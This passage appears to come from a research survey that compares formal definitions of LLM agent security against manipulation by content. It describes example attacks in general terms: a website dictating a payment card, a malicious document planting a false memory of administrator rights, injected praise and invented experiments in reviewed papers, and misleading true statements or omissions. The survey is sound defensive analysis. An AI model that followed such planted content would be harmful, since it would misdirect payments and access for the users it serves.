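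| An attacker controls at most a stated number of sources | The answer stays the same after any change to that many sources, as in a certified vote | Control more sources than the limit |
| The agent has a source the attacker cannot edit | The agent relies on a claim only if that source confirms it | Lie about matters the source doesn't cover |
| A record of the truth exists | The agent's decision agrees with the record | Exploit questions for which there is no record |

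The assumptions in the first two rows do not depend on whether the content the agent reads is true. A spending limit, for example, works equally well whether the invoice is honest or forged. These definitions are precise, and ordinary software can enforce many of them, but they allow the agent to hold some false beliefs.

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents compare claims with external evidence and assess who made them, which is the approach in the third row. The equations for forged data also belong there, because they assume that fields a tool guarantees are separate from text that outsiders wrote. Such an assumption distinguishes the two worlds only for claims that the trusted source covers.

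Some broader definitions also rely on this assumption, though less obviously, through one of their terms. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define a secure action by four properties. The agent must be pursuing an objective the user authorised, and the action must serve that objective. The agent's instructions must come from authenticated sources, and information may go only where permissions allow. To check these properties, they introduce oracle functions, ideal procedures that real software can only approximate. One, H_a, equals 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 otherwise.

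An instruction from a stranger is sometimes legitimate, as when a user asks the agent to follow a recipe from a website. Siu and colleagues therefore allow an unauthenticated source to cause an action if the action serves the objective. In simplified notation, their definition is

secure ⟺ T ∧ (H_a = 1) ∧ (A ∨ H_a = 1) ∧ I

where T means that the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, A that all instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, and I that the flow of information is permitted. The second condition already requires H_a = 1, which makes the third condition true automatically. As written, the rule about sources therefore excludes nothing. It even permits one of the paper's own examples of a violation, in which a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues state that this action serves the shopping objective, so H_a equals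 1.

Almost everything then depends on H_a. If a user wants to pay Acme and the agent pays a forged invoice, the payment serves the user's objective when H_a is based on what the invoice states, but not when it takes into account who owns the receiving account. An oracle needs access to the truth to give the second answer.

The framework handles falsehoods well when a record of the truth exists. In another of its examples, a malicious document leads an agent to store a false memory that Alice has temporary administrator rights, and the agent later gives her access to a database. This is a violation because the system's list of permissions has no such entry. Siu and colleagues derived their four properties from known attacks after analyzing 87 papers, and they do not claim that the properties cover every attack.

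### Judgment integrity

The definition closest to an attack by content comes from Qu and colleagues, who call their property judgment integrity:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ

- q is the user's request.
- d is the untrusted material that the agent has to read.
- δ is something an attacker adds to that material.
- J is the agent's decision, such as a score or a ranking.

An addition is task-irrelevant if it does not change the answer that "a correct reasoner" would give. In the paper-review example, the praise is task-irrelevant because it doesn't change what the paper contributes.

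The definition works well for praise, which everyone can agree should not count, but it is much less clear for false facts. Suppose the attacker adds an invented experiment to the paper. A correct reasoner who reads only the paper would raise the score, so the addition is relevant and the agent may raise its score too. A correct reasoner who knows that nobody ran the experiment would not raise the score, so the agent must ignore the addition. The property therefore covers false facts only if the correct reasoner has access to the truth. But then no agent can satisfy it both when the experiment is real and when it is invented, because the agent cannot tell the two cases apart.

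Qu and colleagues examined eleven defences and found none that guarantees judgment integrity. They anticipate the objection that the property is too vague to be useful, and reply that naming it exposes a gap in defences built around tool calls. This is a fair argument for using the definition to classify failures, but a weaker one for using it as a testing standard, because two testers could disagree about what the correct reasoner knows and reach opposite verdicts on the same agent.

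### Omissions and true statements that mislead

Even a record of the truth would not be enough to identify every attack by content. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) studies attacks that leave the original evidence in place and add one truthful sentence about how a piece of it bears on a conclusion. Such a sentence can lead an agent to a false belief, but a definition based on falsehood would not count it as an attack. The paper's tests cover 18 target systems and two tasks: drawing conclusions from biomedical findings and detecting security flaws in software.

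Omissions cause the same difficulty, and economists have studied them for decades. *Verification Required* (2026) applies their work to language-model agents. It distinguishes cheap talk, in which a sender can make any claim without penalty and the receiver cannot reliably check it, from disclosure games, in which the sender can prove facts but chooses which ones to reveal. In the classic theory, cheap talk can become uninformative as the two parties' interests diverge. When proof is easy to provide and check, receivers become suspicious of silence, which gradually pushes senders to reveal the truth.

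In the loud kettle example, this gives an agent a reason to notice what the listing leaves out. If every maker can cheaply measure the noise and prove the result, a listing without a noise figure probably belongs to a loud kettle. The inference fails if small firms rarely measure noise, or if the agent doesn't know that noise matters to its user. A definition of a misleading omission therefore needs assumptions about what the seller knew, what it could have proved, and what the buyer would have wanted to know.

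### Would a general definition need a theory of warranted belief?

A definition that covered falsehoods, omissions and misleading truths would probably have to refer to warranted belief, meaning belief that the available evidence justifies. An attack would then be any content that someone supplies to make an agent believe something its evidence does not justify.

Whether a belief is warranted is separate from whether it is true. An agent might check Acme's invoice against the purchase order, the supplier record and last month's payment, and still lose the money because a fraudster had altered all three. It had good support for a false belief. Another agent might pay an honest invoice without checking anything, so its belief is true but poorly supported. A test based only on outcomes would fail the careful agent and pass the careless one, even though the careless one would lose money on the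 first forged invoice it received. Under a definition based on warrant, the careful agent would pass and the careless one would fail, but the fraud against the careful agent would have to be classified as something other than the agent's mistake.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that current systems have no explicit way to check whether reliable evidence supports a new belief, whether its source is independent, and whether the belief should spread to memory or to other agents. The system it proposes records each change of belief with its evidence and the reliability of the source, so that software or a person can inspect them. Such a record would show that an agent had relied on six pages by the same author, but it would not determine how many independent pages are enough to support a belief.

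The argument against waiting for a general definition is that security proofs have always depended on assumptions. The fence theorem excludes attackers who can see timing, and a certified vote fails if the attacker controls too many documents, but both are still useful. Engineers can often check whether the assumptions hold, for example by finding out who can edit the supplier records. For a company that pays invoices, a precise guarantee about recipients and amounts is more useful than a general definition that nobody can apply.

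The argument for a general definition is that partial definitions may all leave out the same thing without anyone noticing. An agent could satisfy every rule on labels, branches and votes and still recommend the loud kettle. Qu and colleagues compare their goal to CompCert, a compiler proven to produce programs that behave as their source code prescribes. That proof was possible because the programming language C can be given an exact mathematical meaning. But nobody has defined as exactly what a careful reader should conclude from ten product listings, and careful readers often disagree.
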